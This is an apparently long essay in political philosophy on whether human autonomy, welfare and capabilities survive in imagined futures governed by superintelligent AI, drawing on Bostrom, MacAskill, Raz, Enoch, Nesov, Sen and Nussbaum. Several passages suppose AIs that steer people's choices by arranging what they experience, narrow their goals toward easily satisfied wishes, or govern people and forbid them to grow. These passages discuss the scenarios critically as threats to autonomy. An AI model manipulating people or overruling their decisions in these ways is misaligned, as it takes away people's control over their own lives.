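Losing one's job is the smaller problem in such a world. According to Matthew Hammerton's review *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom calls this shallow redundancy and thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport and conversation could deal with it. Deep redundancy extends to the things people do for their own improvement. Nobody would need to exercise or study, because tiny machines could condition people's muscles while they slept and AIs could edit knowledge into their brains. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities to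 an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the squishy parts together, and wonders whether people without such necessities would become "contented pleasure blobs".

Bostrom thinks a good deal would survive, including pleasure, which he suspects might be the most important single thing. People could combine it with rich experiences of beauty and truth. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into 18 holes using only a club. Some purposes would be less artificial, because people care who does a thing as well as whether it gets done. A bride who asks a friend to give a speech may not want an AI's speech, even a better one. Traditions can work the same way, since a robot can't keep up a family's customs on its behalf. Bostrom also expects people to notice subtler values, many of them aesthetic, once urgent needs no longer take up their attention.

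Hammerton finds much of this persuasive but notes that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against the loss of purpose. On Thaddeus Metz's prominent theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a solved world couldn't do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating the good might be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* doubts that even sport would survive. If a computer could predict exactly how much every weightlifter could lift after a year's training, there would be little reason to hold a competition.

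Bostrom also considers what life would be like if people had developed as far as they could. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he compares it to a "living kaleidoscope", which keeps producing new patterns within fixed rules. That is a good description of Care at its best. Yet he told Clearer Thinking that it would be a bit of a letdown if humans carried on in exactly their current forms for millions of years. The two remarks are compatible because such a life may be fine for people who have already grown as far as they can, but Care stops them close to where they started. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* goes further and calls it a fantasy that humans could rule a solved universe while keeping their present biology and desires.

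The solved world also poses a problem for people who value growth. If AIs can install any skill, years of study lose their practical point in Open growth, just as they do in Care. Growth there would be self-directed because people chose what to become, whether or not they worked for it. They might still choose to take their time. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives might save some discoveries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne.

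### Better Futures and Positive Alignment

In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as avoiding catastrophe. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving future would on average be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, but he thinks it is probably harder to make progress on improving surviving futures than on preventing catastrophe.

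One of the essays, written with Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace and do almost anything they like. It argues that even this world could miss most of the value available, because the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. One serious mistake, such as one about how to treat digital minds, could then lose most of that value.

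A mistake about welfare could be just as serious. Today the main theories of welfare mostly agree in practice, since money, health and education help people according to all of them. Once technology can design minds, the theories will no longer agree. A future full of blissful "happiness machines" with no meaningful autonomy or growth could be close to ideal for a hedonist, but nearly worthless to someone whose list of objective goods includes autonomy and growth.

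This doesn't settle how far people should grow, because the best use of resources might be a few very long-lived beings or a vast number with less welfare each, depending on how one values populations of different sizes. But MacAskill's advice for acting under such uncertainty counts against permanent limits. He wants to reach what he calls viatopia, a state in which many futures remain open and society can guide itself toward the best ones. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws expire after a period such as 20 years unless people reauthorise them. The permanent limits in Oversight and Care could not meet this standard, though a temporary ban on enhancement could.

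In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) focus on AI systems that people could build sooner. The team, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. They want AIs to actively support human flourishing too. They treat perfectionism as a fourth theory of welfare alongside the usual three, and decline to choose between them. They argue that users and communities should decide what flourishing means for them, because an AI that decided on their behalf would be paternalistic.

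To measure success, they propose long-term studies of whether an AI acts as a scaffold that helps people grow or a crutch that leaves them dependent. A good AI tutor, for example, would help a student finish today's problem and also make her better able to do the next one alone. Such studies would detect whether people lost their abilities while living comfortably. They might not detect a limit on how far people could grow, because the AIs in Care could be excellent tutors right up to that limit. Letting users choose their own goals is harder to reconcile with Care, whose AIs would have to turn away a student who wanted to outgrow human ability, even if she endangered nobody.

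### If nobody is worse off

The four test futures could be similarly good on welfare alone. Good lives are most certain under Care. Oversight leaves more room for human mistakes, and Open growth probably offers better lives at best but more ways for them to go wrong. Small share could be as comfortable as any, if Nesov is right that good human lives need few resources.

A welfarist, who thinks that only welfare ultimately matters, can therefore ask a hard question of anyone who values growth. Suppose the limit in Care makes nobody's life worse. Everyone is just as happy as she would have been without it, has what she wants, and still has plenty to learn. What, then, is wrong with the limit? The objection can't be that people lack powers they might have had, because everyone lacks countless possible powers and few of us feel deprived. Bostrom's book illustrates this with a story about a space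 heater that inherits a fortune. Its trustees can't work out how to benefit a heater, so they use AI to make it intelligent, and eventually superintelligent. One character asks whether it would have been right to let the heater refuse, and it's hard to see what it would have lost by staying a heater.

But the comparison with a heater is imperfect, because people already have interests. They can also be worse off without knowing it, as the monk may have been. If posthuman lives contain goods as far beyond ours as Shakespeare is beyond an oyster, the limit deprives people in Care of a great deal of welfare, at least on Mill's view or on most objective lists. The welfarist can fairly answer that nobody knows whether such goods exist. But a permanent limit stops anyone from finding out, which gives even a welfarist a reason to oppose it.

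If welfarists are right that the limit lowers nobody's welfare, defenders of growth must object to it on other grounds. Parents might secretly turn away every job offer that would take their adult daughter far from home. She might be exactly as happy in her current job and never find out, but many people would still say that her parents had wronged her.

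## Autonomy: whether people run their own lives

The parents who turned away their daughter's job offers may not have made her life worse, but they interfered with her autonomy by taking over a decision that was hers. The best-known modern account of autonomy comes from Joseph Raz, whose theory of authority would let a wise AI give orders on some subjects. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes autonomous people as part authors of their lives. They are only part authors because nobody chooses their parents, their century or most of what happens to them.

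### Raz's three conditions

Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list Raz's three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The mental abilities are those a person needs to form plans and carry them out. Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation by other people.

Raz uses two imaginary cases to explain what makes options adequate. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will spend the rest of his life there, with enough food to survive. His choices are all trivial, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Any choice she makes could kill her, and staying alive takes all her intelligence and willpower, so she never has time to think about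 anything else. An autonomous person needs some choices that matter in the long run and some that don't, with real variety among them.

In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall uses the Man in the Pit to argue that independence from others isn't enough for autonomy. Nobody pushed the man or tricked him into falling, yet he can't live on his own terms.

It's harder to say how many options are enough. Raz suggests that people need options that let them use "all the capacities human beings have innate drive to exercise", and let them decline to develop any of these. His examples are drives to move around, stimulate our senses, engage our imagination and affections, and occupy our minds. Wall objects that a traditional Amish community passes this test, though it offers its members few ways of life. He also asks why people should settle for an adequate range. If someone already has enough options and we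 could easily offer another that interests him, his autonomy gives us a reason to offer it.

More options are not always better, though. Some tempt people away from plans they care about, and new ones can crowd out old ones. Wall describes a man who has built his life around a family farm. If the market destroys family farming, he may have hundreds of other jobs to choose from and still be unable to live the life he chose.

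### Endorsing one's own desires

Procedural accounts define autonomy less by a person's circumstances than by how she relates to her own desires. On Harry Frankfurt's account, the most influential of these, a woman who craves a cigarette but wants not to act on the craving is in conflict with herself. She acts autonomously when she acts on a desire that she wholeheartedly wants to act on. The content of the desire doesn't matter, so she could autonomously choose to be a nun or a soldier.

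The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two related problems with the view that a desire is a person's own if she approves of it. The approval itself seems to need further approval, and so on without end. And whoever manipulated her into having the desire could also have manipulated her into approving of it. Some philosophers therefore add the condition that she must have come to have the desire in the right way.

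Others think autonomy requires more than a good history. Marina Oshana imagines a woman in Afghanistan under the Taliban who has embraced subservience because she believes her religion requires it. As *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* explains, Oshana considers her clearly not autonomous, since other people control how she lives. Defenders of procedural accounts can reply that this denies autonomy to anyone who freely chooses an obedient life, including some nuns and soldiers.

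Philosophers may never agree about such people. But in a world with superintelligence, a person's approval of a desire on reflection would be weak evidence of autonomy, because an AI might be able to produce both the desire and the approval. How the person came to have the desire would matter much more.

### Steering without force or lies

An AI could influence people without rewiring their brains. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, considers much milder interventions, such as an employer enrolling workers in a pension plan by default, knowing that most will stay in it. Anyone can leave by ticking a box, and the employer may be completely open about what it is doing. Default enrolment involves no coercion or deception and removes no options, yet many people feel that it offends against autonomy.

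To explain the feeling, Enoch distinguishes between having the final word, which he calls sovereignty, and living by one's deep commitments, which he calls non-alienation. If he breaks his diet by eating a dessert, he has the final word but betrays a commitment. If his son takes the dessert away, he keeps to the diet but loses the final word. The worker with the default pension has both, since she can refuse the plan and it gives her the secure old age she wants. But Enoch argues that the two aren't connected in the right way. Her life matches her commitments because someone else designed the form well, and her own control had little to do with it. He compares this to a correct guess, which on some accounts isn't knowledge because the person's own ability didn't lead her to the answer.

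Enoch also imagines someone who raises holiday plans only after a good dinner, when his partner is most likely to agree. Doing this once or twice is a small flaw in a marriage. But if he handled almost every conversation this way, she would have little control over her half of their life together. A superintelligence could do the same to everyone, with much better timing, and people might approve of every result.

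### Nesov on what a superintelligence cannot decide

Nesov thinks people's autonomy could survive a superintelligence just as it survives the laws of physics. In *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), he bases this on compatibilism, a standard view of free will. Compatibilists hold that even if the laws of physics settle everything a person does, she still makes decisions, because her deciding is part of how physics settles it. When a woman thinks over a job offer and declines, every particle in her brain obeys physical law, but she still declines because of her own thinking.

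Nesov then argues that predicting a decision is different from making it. He compares the predictor to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. The machine may take quite different steps from those the programmer wrote, but her code still determines what the program does, even if someone later deletes the code. Likewise, an AI could predict a person's choice by a faster method than her brain uses to make it, and the choice would still come from her.

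Suppose an AI shows a diner a formal proof that she will order the soup. If she would respond by ordering the fish, the AI could never show her a correct proof that she will order the soup. If she always does what such proofs predict, her own habit of deferring makes them true, which Nesov calls "no way to live". One commenter replied that the AI would look for a proof that she would find compelling. The example limits only what an AI can tell a stubborn person about her choice, since it could still predict the choice without telling her.

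Manipulation is more difficult for Nesov, because an AI that manipulates people does more than predict them. He treats extreme manipulation as replacing someone. If an AI turned a woman into a person with different values, the decisions that followed wouldn't be hers, because she would no longer be there to make them. This argument requires an account of which changes a person survives, and he tries to give one in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025).

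He asks us to imagine every life a person could have led, in full detail and under every possible influence. Each life depends on chance, such as whom she met at twenty, but the whole collection doesn't, because it includes every way chance could have gone. We then discard the lives in which something overwrites her mind. The remaining lives include some in which no superintelligence or very skilled swindler exists, and others in which her thinking improves gently, with tools that help her work out what to do. Her decisions across all the remaining lives together define what she would legitimately decide.

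Someone has to decide which lives to discard and how to combine the decisions made in the others. Nesov wants the person herself to settle most of this from within the lives, and hopes for a stable answer, roughly a rule for discarding lives that she would endorse in the lives it keeps. But there could be several such rules. For example, she may endorse keeping the lives in which she joins a strict sect when she is a member, but if those lives are discarded, she may endorse that rule as an outsider.

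The construction explains why Nesov says a superintelligence cannot make your decisions for you. It can gather facts, carry out your plans and perhaps foresee your choice. But it can only find out what you would decide by letting you decide, in reality or in a faithful simulation. Otherwise it would be making its own decision about you. It also can't make deciding easier, except by giving help you would seek within those lives.

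This is close to being true by definition, but it has more substance if many good things have no single correct ranking, as Wall assumes. If a life of music would be neither better nor worse for someone than a life of mathematics, then no intelligence, however great, could discover which she should lead, and she has to settle it by choosing. *Autonomía personal y pluralismo de valores en el liberalismo de Joseph Raz* (Toscano Méndez, 2022) argues that this gives autonomy a value that doesn't depend on modern social conditions, although Raz sometimes seems to suggest that it does. If so, autonomy should still matter after AGI.

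### Choosing what people see

Several commenters on the 2024 essay objected that an AI that controls what you experience can control what you choose. One compared this to a cook who controls whether water boils by lighting the stove, without directing the individual molecules. In the same way, an AI can control your choice by predicting how you would respond to each situation and arranging the one that produces the response it wants. Another commenter imagined a superintelligence that finds a woman a spouse by making another person's self-driving car bump into hers when both are in the mood to meet someone. He thought this could count as help, much like a friend's seating plan at a dinner party.

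Nesov replied that a strongly manipulated person is no longer present, and that her response to one contrived situation is little evidence of how she would behave in general. The second point suggests a test. An AI that introduces a woman to a charity isn't taking over her decision if she would give her savings to it in almost all her possible lives, but it probably is if she would do so only after one precisely arranged week.

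But the test is less useful for a marriage. Most people would marry their actual spouse in only a tiny fraction of their possible lives, yet we don't usually conclude that the choice wasn't theirs. The difference seems to be whether someone planned the meeting, and why.

It is also more natural to say that a manipulated person is still there, with too little control over her life, than to say that she has gone. As one commenter pointed out, people who obey a cult leader can change their minds and leave.

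I think the objection succeeds against any claim that people's decisions would be safe, but Nesov doesn't quite claim that. He concedes that his definition is "not very useful" for keeping people's decisions their own in practice, and offers it as a way to state what we should want. The definition does show that superior intelligence alone needn't end autonomy, and that whether autonomy survives would depend on how the AI uses its intelligence.

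### Losing the skill of deciding

A commenter on the 2025 essay raised a different worry, that even without being manipulated, people might defer to AIs so often that they never develop decision-making skills such as controlling short-term urges. A man who has asked an AI what to do since he was four may be free to ignore its advice at forty but not know how to manage without it.

Nesov answered that he was addressing the claim that humans would naturally become unnecessary in a world that kept them around. He argued that people's decisions can still be worked out through their possible lives, and that these decisions are enough to help them grow more capable of acting on what they want.

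This does little for the man of forty, who lacks excellent judgment even if his counterparts in other possible lives have it. Wall discusses a similar case, adapted from Amartya Sen, in which someone gets exactly what she would have chosen but has no say in whether she gets it, so she isn't shaping her life even though it suits her. Nesov might reply that the decisions she makes in a faithfully simulated life are as much hers as those she makes in a physical one, and he accepts that humanity might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination. For readers who find this hard to accept, the objection stands. The problem it raises may also be the easier one to fix, since an AI could insist that people practise, as a good teacher does.

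### AIs that narrow people's goals

Many researchers want to build AIs that do what people intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that even if they succeed, these AIs could wear down people's control over their lives. An AI that interacts with people every day helps form their intentions. If its task is to satisfy people, it may steer them toward simpler wishes because those are easier to satisfy.

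People could lose a great deal of control over their lives and feel as free as ever. According to one leading theory, the brain creates the feeling of control by predicting what an action will do and comparing the prediction with what happens. This comparison helps people distinguish moving their own arm from having someone lift it, but it doesn't reveal where the goal behind the movement came from.

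Mitelut and colleagues also worry about prediction itself. They cite brain-scanning studies in which researchers predicted simple choices, such as which button someone would press, better than chance several seconds before the movement. They ask whether people would still be agents if machines could do this reliably. Nesov's answer seems better here, because a husband still chooses his own meal even if his wife knows what he will order. Still, an AI would need to predict people's choices, among other abilities, to choose for them by controlling what they see.

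One proposal is for AIs to protect agency directly. Each of a person's available goals gets a score based on how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it, and the scores are added up. Suppose she has two goals worth 5 each, for a total of 10. An AI's advice raises one to 9 and lowers the other to 2, so the total rises to 11 and the advice looks good. So that large gains don't hide losses, the new score of any goal that has become worse is multiplied by a penalty factor. With a factor of zero, the total is 9, and the advice looks bad. AIs would weigh this score alongside what people ask for, and would do so for everyone the advice affects. Since nobody could trace all the effects, the proposal includes using human rights as a practical guide.

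*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a forum summary of the paper, describes a simulation in which artificial "humans" chose repeatedly among four actions that were equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifted at random, and an AI that recommended actions also nudged their values slightly. In one version, the AI's influence was only 1/200 as strong as the random changes, yet over 10,000 steps the humans ended up choosing a single action almost every time. They also earned much more reward than they did without the AI.

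The simulation makes the worry more concrete but is far from a proof. It assumes that recommendations change what things are worth to people, and the simulated people pursue reward and don't value having choices for its own sake. Real people often resent being predictable, and some leave a town because everyone there knows what they'll do next. The summary's statement that AIs are "guaranteed" to reduce human agency is much stronger than the evidence supports.

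A related objection from a commenter on the summary was that people want several good options, so an AI that learned human values should learn to preserve those options. The respondent broadly agreed but argued that agency needs special priority because human values are flexible and an AI could gradually change them. Both points seem right. An AI that understood how much people value choice today would have a reason to protect it, but one that followed whatever people approved of at the time could gradually lead them to stop caring about choice.

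### Autonomy within a fixed range

Oversight would leave most people about as autonomous as citizens of a liberal democracy are today. They would still need protection from manipulation, because an AI that can't overrule people may be able to persuade them.

Care could do nearly as well, even though AIs govern it. People there can move, love, imagine and learn for centuries, so they easily have enough options by Raz's test. Most would never want to do anything beyond the limit on ability. If the AIs raised children never to want more, Care would fail the independence condition. But if the AIs left people's wishes alone, only those who wanted to exceed the limit would be coerced.

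In Small share, people might be more independent than in Care, because AIs that care little about human lives have less reason to shape them. People could also have adequate options for a long time, though someone who wanted a much larger mind would eventually run out of matter for it. Wall thinks the difference between interference by other people and natural obstacles matters less to the value of our options than philosophers usually suppose. If he is right, a shortage of matter could restrict that person's autonomy about as much as a ban on larger minds.

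Open growth offers the widest range of options but may make it hardest to stay independent. The woman with a memory the size of a library could probably talk her unenhanced brother into almost anything. He could protect himself by growing too, but then he would be growing because he had to. Like Wall's farmer, he might also see the life he chose disappear as his friends acquired new senses and lost interest in his company.

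On autonomy alone, then, a well-run Care might match or even beat Open growth. To see what autonomy leaves out, suppose the limit in Care were so much lower that nobody could learn mathematics beyond arithmetic or play anything harder than a nursery tune. People would still choose their own work, friends and beliefs, and approve of their choices on reflection. Their minds would be busy and their senses engaged, and nobody would manipulate them. They could be fully autonomous within this small range, yet most of us would think something had gone badly wrong.

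Raz could object that these people can't develop all their abilities, but that depends on whether we count the abilities they would have without the limit. If we do, the same objection might apply to the higher limit in Care. Wall could say that a wider range of options would be better for anyone interested in the extra ones. But people don't long to play a sonata in a world where nobody has ever heard one, so even by his standard they would be missing very little.

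## Capabilities: what people are able to do and be

People who are allowed to learn nothing beyond arithmetic and nursery tunes can still run their own lives and enjoy them. To say what is wrong with their situation, we need a standard based on what people could do, whether or not they want to do it. The economist Amartya Sen proposed one in *Equality of What?* (1979), and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory of justice on it. In their capability approach, we judge a society by what each person in it is able to do and be.

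The approach clearly counts against the nursery-tune world. It is much harder to say whether it also counts against Care, whose limit is roughly the best human ability so far.

### Why resources and satisfaction are not enough

Sen considers a disabled man who gets less happiness from any given income than other people do. A government trying to maximise total happiness might give him less money than everyone else, because others would gain more happiness from it. A government that followed the philosopher John Rawls would judge how well off people are by their share of basic goods, such as liberties and income, and so would ignore his disability. A government trying to make everyone equally happy would help him only if he was unhappy. If he is naturally cheerful, as Sen supposes, none of these governments would give him extra help, even though he still can't get around.

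In *The Standard of Living* (1985), Sen uses the term "functionings" for the things a person does and is, such as being well nourished, entertaining friends and appearing in public without shame. A capability is the ability to achieve a functioning. Since nobody can do everything at once, a person's capability set consists of the combinations of functionings she could choose from. For example, a nurse might be able to have breakfast with her children if she works nights, or sing in a choir if she works days, but not both.

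Sen also compares two poor men. The richer one buys and eats more food, but he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is more undernourished. Sen thinks the richer man obviously doesn't have the higher standard of living.

A conversion factor is anything that helps a person turn a resource into a real opportunity. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) describes three kinds: personal factors such as metabolism and reading skills, social factors such as customs and hierarchies, and environmental factors such as climate and location. A bicycle greatly extends what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has good cycle paths, but is of little use in a desert.

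The same would be true of a machine that could multiply anyone's memory. In Open growth, a woman could use it. In Care, she might own one but have no opportunity to use it, because the AIs forbid it. In Small share, nobody would stop her, but she might lack the matter and energy to run a memory that large.

### Fasting and starving

In Sen's best-known example, two people are equally undernourished. One is starving because she is very poor, and the other is fasting for religious reasons. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

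Sen uses a more abstract case to argue that unused options have value. Suppose you choose the first of four possible ways of life, and the other three then become unavailable. You still have the life you wanted, but Sen thinks it is "not absurd" to say that your standard of living has fallen a little. He suggests that choosing a life when there are alternatives may even be a different functioning from living the same way without any.

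In Open growth, the brother who stays as he was born resembles the person who fasts, because he has the option to do otherwise. A man in Care might have an identical day, but he cannot go beyond the human range. On Sen's view, the brother is better off in at least one respect.

The difference may be small, though. A starving woman badly wants to eat, whereas the man in Care may have lost only an option he would have turned down. Sen also says that freedom depends on the quality of the options as well as their number. Being unable to acquire a posthuman mind is therefore a serious loss only if such a mind would be good to have.

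### Learning to want little

People often stop wanting what they can't have. Sen describes a man who is poor, ill and overworked, but satisfied with his lot because of religion or propaganda. His satisfaction doesn't show that he is doing well. Sen thinks people in such situations may value better things as much as anyone does but lack the hope to desire them. We would learn more from what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection".

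*Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) applies this to women whose preferences have adjusted to second-class status. A government that only asks these women what they want will tend to leave that status unchanged.

If a poll in Care found that nearly everyone was content with the limit on ability, this would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing by it. They would have grown up without meeting anyone who had exceeded the limit, and longing for the impossible is painful. Nussbaum (2014) argues that having capabilities encourages people to hope for more, and so helps prevent pessimistic preferences from forming. If she is right, lifting the limit might lead people to want abilities beyond it, even though their lack of such desires had seemed to justify the limit.

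But adaptation isn't always a sign that something is wrong. Most of us have accepted that we can't breathe underwater. The overworked man is ill and exhausted, which is bad whatever he says about it, and Nussbaum can point to unjust laws and customs. We can't point to anything similar in Care unless we already think that lacking posthuman powers is a deprivation, or that the limit is unjust. Adaptive preferences therefore give us a reason to discount what people in Care say in favour of the limit, but they don't show that the limit harms anyone.

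### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Sen has never endorsed a definitive list of the capabilities that matter most, partly out of respect for democratic debate. Nussbaum (2011), in *The Central Capabilities*, argues that a theory of justice needs one. In her view, a decent society must bring every citizen up to an ample threshold of ten capabilities:

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
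2. Bodily health: having good health, food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely and safely, with choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using them in ways that education has cultivated.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without crippling fear.
6. Practical reason: forming an idea of the good and planning one's life in light of it.
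7. Affiliation: living with others and having the standing of an equal.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and being able to own property and seek work on equal terms.

The threshold is what a life worthy of human dignity requires. A society can't make up for a shortfall in one capability by providing more of another, so a rich and healthy citizen still has a complaint if she can't practise her religion. People who need more help to reach the threshold should get more. Governments should generally give adults opportunities and let them decide whether to use them, but may require children to go to school.

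Nussbaum also distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which also require conditions that let the person use them. For example, a state that teaches its citizens to argue about politics but jails them for doing so gives them only the internal capability.

The nursery-tune world fails on the fourth item, which includes basic training in mathematics and science. Care could provide the first nine, but it fails on the political half of the tenth because people have no effective say in how the AIs govern. That failure is unrelated to growth, since Care would still fail if the AIs raised the limit a thousandfold and kept all the power. Oversight could pass on all ten, even though it permanently bans radical enhancement.

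### How AI ethics uses the approach

Ratti and Graves propose that AI ethics should study how AI tools affect Nussbaum's central capabilities. For any tool, they ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from it and how its designers have accounted for them.

One of their examples is a widely used American algorithm for predicting health risks. Researchers reported in 2019 that it wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm used healthcare spending as a measure of need, which works only for people who can get care. Someone with no insurance and no clinic nearby may spend very little even if she is very ill.

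Ratti and Graves also imagine an AI that chooses which diabetes patients receive nutritious meals at home. If its designers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the programme may fail people in insecure housing. To catch such mistakes, Ratti and Graves suggest that developers document how they built a tool, and that ethicists or social scientists then look for hidden assumptions and discuss changes to the design.

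Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) uses the capability approach to illustrate different ways of doing AI ethics. One is to judge AI by commitments people already have. Ratti cites a 2019 United Nations roadmap that would evaluate AI systems by existing development goals and human rights, with special attention to poorer countries.

Both papers are about what people need now. That is reasonable for hospital software, but a growth ceiling would pass such an audit as long as everyone under it kept the ten capabilities. Ratti and Graves come closest to addressing this when they remark that technology can change people's idea of what a capability is, as social media has changed ideas of friendship. Enhancement might similarly change what people regard as an adequate use of imagination and thought.

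### Does the approach support growth beyond the human range?

Sen's version supports growth most strongly, because it sets no point at which people have enough freedom. If new senses or a larger memory would open up valuable ways of living, his approach gives us a reason to want them available. *Biomedical Enhancements as Justice* (2015) argues from Sen's work that enhancement is more than permissible. IEET's *We Can Flourish as More than Human* draws on Nussbaum instead, and proposes judging real and imagined societies by the opportunities for flourishing they offer or deny.

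In *The Case for Enhancing People* (2011), the science writer Ronald Bailey adopts Sarah Chan and John Harris's definition of an enhancement as any intervention that "increases our general capabilities for human flourishing". This makes enhancement sound good by definition, but leaves open whether a mind far beyond the human range would flourish as a human, and whether that would matter.

Sen's account of poverty offers another argument. He notes that societies may raise the minimum they consider acceptable as they grow richer, and that even an unchanged minimum can take more resources to reach. Following other people's conversations may require a television in a country where most people own one. Among the enhanced minds of Open growth, it might require a larger mind. But this argument works only where some people have already grown. In Care, nobody can get ahead of the rest, so the accepted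 minimum might never rise, and people may not notice that they lack anything.

Nussbaum is much more sceptical of expanding freedom in general. She points out that some freedoms restrict others, as a factory's freedom to pollute restricts its neighbours' freedom to breathe clean air. Some are trivial, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Others are unjust in themselves, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment. Sen replied in a 2001 discussion that freedom, like male strength, is always good in itself but can be used badly. Nussbaum found this unconvincing because she thinks some freedoms are unjust by definition.

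I think Sen's comparison works better for growth than for her examples. A larger memory, like physical strength, can serve good or bad ends. But the freedom to become powerful enough to rule one's neighbours would be one of the unjust freedoms, so supporters of growth need to specify which freedom they want to protect.

Those who count growth beyond the human range as a capability also need to show that it is important. Adam Smith wrote that a lack of education leaves people "mutilated and deformed". Nussbaum agrees about education, but notes that we wouldn't say this of a child who never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. Nor would we say it of a child whose capacity for cruelty never developed. It isn't obvious whether a person who can't grow beyond the human range is more like the uneducated child or the one who can't whistle upside down.

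Nussbaum settles such questions by showing how a proposed entitlement relates to others. She defends play partly by describing women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework, which leaves little time for friends or politics. A similar argument for growth would be that people can't take an effective part in politics if they can't understand what AIs are planning. This is a good argument for larger minds, but only up to the point where people understand enough to take part.

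Nussbaum's theory is deliberately incomplete above the threshold. She leaves decisions about less central freedoms to ordinary politics, which might permit, fund or ban radical enhancement. Voters in Oversight could therefore ban it without violating her theory, unless opponents of the ban could show that a life without the option falls short of human dignity.

Goldin (2023), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, thinks Nussbaum's capabilities approach can support an appeal to a human essence, which would give critics of enhancement a better basis than disgust. Nussbaum's list does assume a human scale in places, as when it refers to a life of normal length. But she says she doesn't derive values from human nature, and she treats the list as open to revision. If most people lived for a thousand years, the normal length of a life would presumably change.

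Nussbaum (2002) allows that parents might be right, and might even have a duty, to make some genetic changes for their children's good, but warns that society could become more uniform and lose valuable forms of life. *Nussbaum’s Capability Approach and the Structural Analogy of Educational …* compares genetic enhancement to education and notes that neither is automatically good.

Sen's version therefore gives us a reason to regret a growth ceiling if larger minds would be good to have, whereas Nussbaum's gives us a reason to object only if the ceiling keeps someone below the threshold.

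### A capability to enlarge one's capabilities

The growth criterion depends on people's capability to enlarge their capabilities, meaning their real opportunity to add to what they can do and be. A survey of their present abilities could miss this. Two translators might know the same two languages, earn the same salary, be equally healthy, and be able to do all the same things in their current jobs and homes. But if the first lives in a country where anyone may study whatever she likes, and the second lives in one that forbids her to learn another language, the first has a greater capability to enlarge her capabilities.

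If we count learning as a functioning and compare the translators' whole lives, their capabilities aren't equal, since only the first can sign up for a Russian class. But a separate name for this difference is still useful, because someone can have many abilities and no way to add to them.

Nussbaum's notion of basic capabilities, the innate faculties that make later training possible, comes close to this. But the second translator may have as much innate talent as the first. She lacks permission to use it, and other people might lack the time, teachers or materials.

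Someone who can do less now can have more room to grow. After three centuries in Care, a woman might be as good at both mathematics and the cello as the best people alive today. The unenhanced brother in Open growth can do far less, but he could eventually surpass her if he chose to, while she has to stop improving.

Nussbaum's idea of dignity gives this capability some support, because she links dignity to active striving. She notes that many people with severe cognitive disabilities might be satisfied without an education, but argues that schools should still develop their minds because dignity requires more than satisfaction. A defender of growth can ask why the entitlement to develop one's mind should end at the level the best humans have already reached.

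Nussbaum could answer that other people's duty to help has to end somewhere. Since teachers and materials cost money, that is a good reason to stop paying for someone's growth past a threshold, but not to forbid that growth, as Care does. A town that has given every child a good education may refuse to fund a student's fourth doctorate, but it would need a different reason to ban that student from the library.

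## Measuring what people can achieve: formal definitions

A student banned from the library has fewer real opportunities than one who may read there, but the capability approach offers no simple way to calculate how many fewer. Some AI researchers have tried to quantify what an agent can do, partly so that they can build machines that protect or increase it. If such a measure captured people's room to grow, we could in principle use it to compare futures.

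### Empowerment as channel capacity

The best-known measure comes from research on robots and simulated animals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment as the most information its actions could carry into what it later senses. They borrow the idea of channel capacity, which engineers use to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. The agent is the sender, the world is the line, and the agent's own senses are the receiver. In symbols:

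Empowerment = max MI(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards. MI is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Suppose a man in a hallway can open one of four doors. If each leads to a different room, he has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two lead to the same room, he has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and if all four do, he has none. He also has none if a machine picks the room at random whichever door he opens, because his choice makes no difference.

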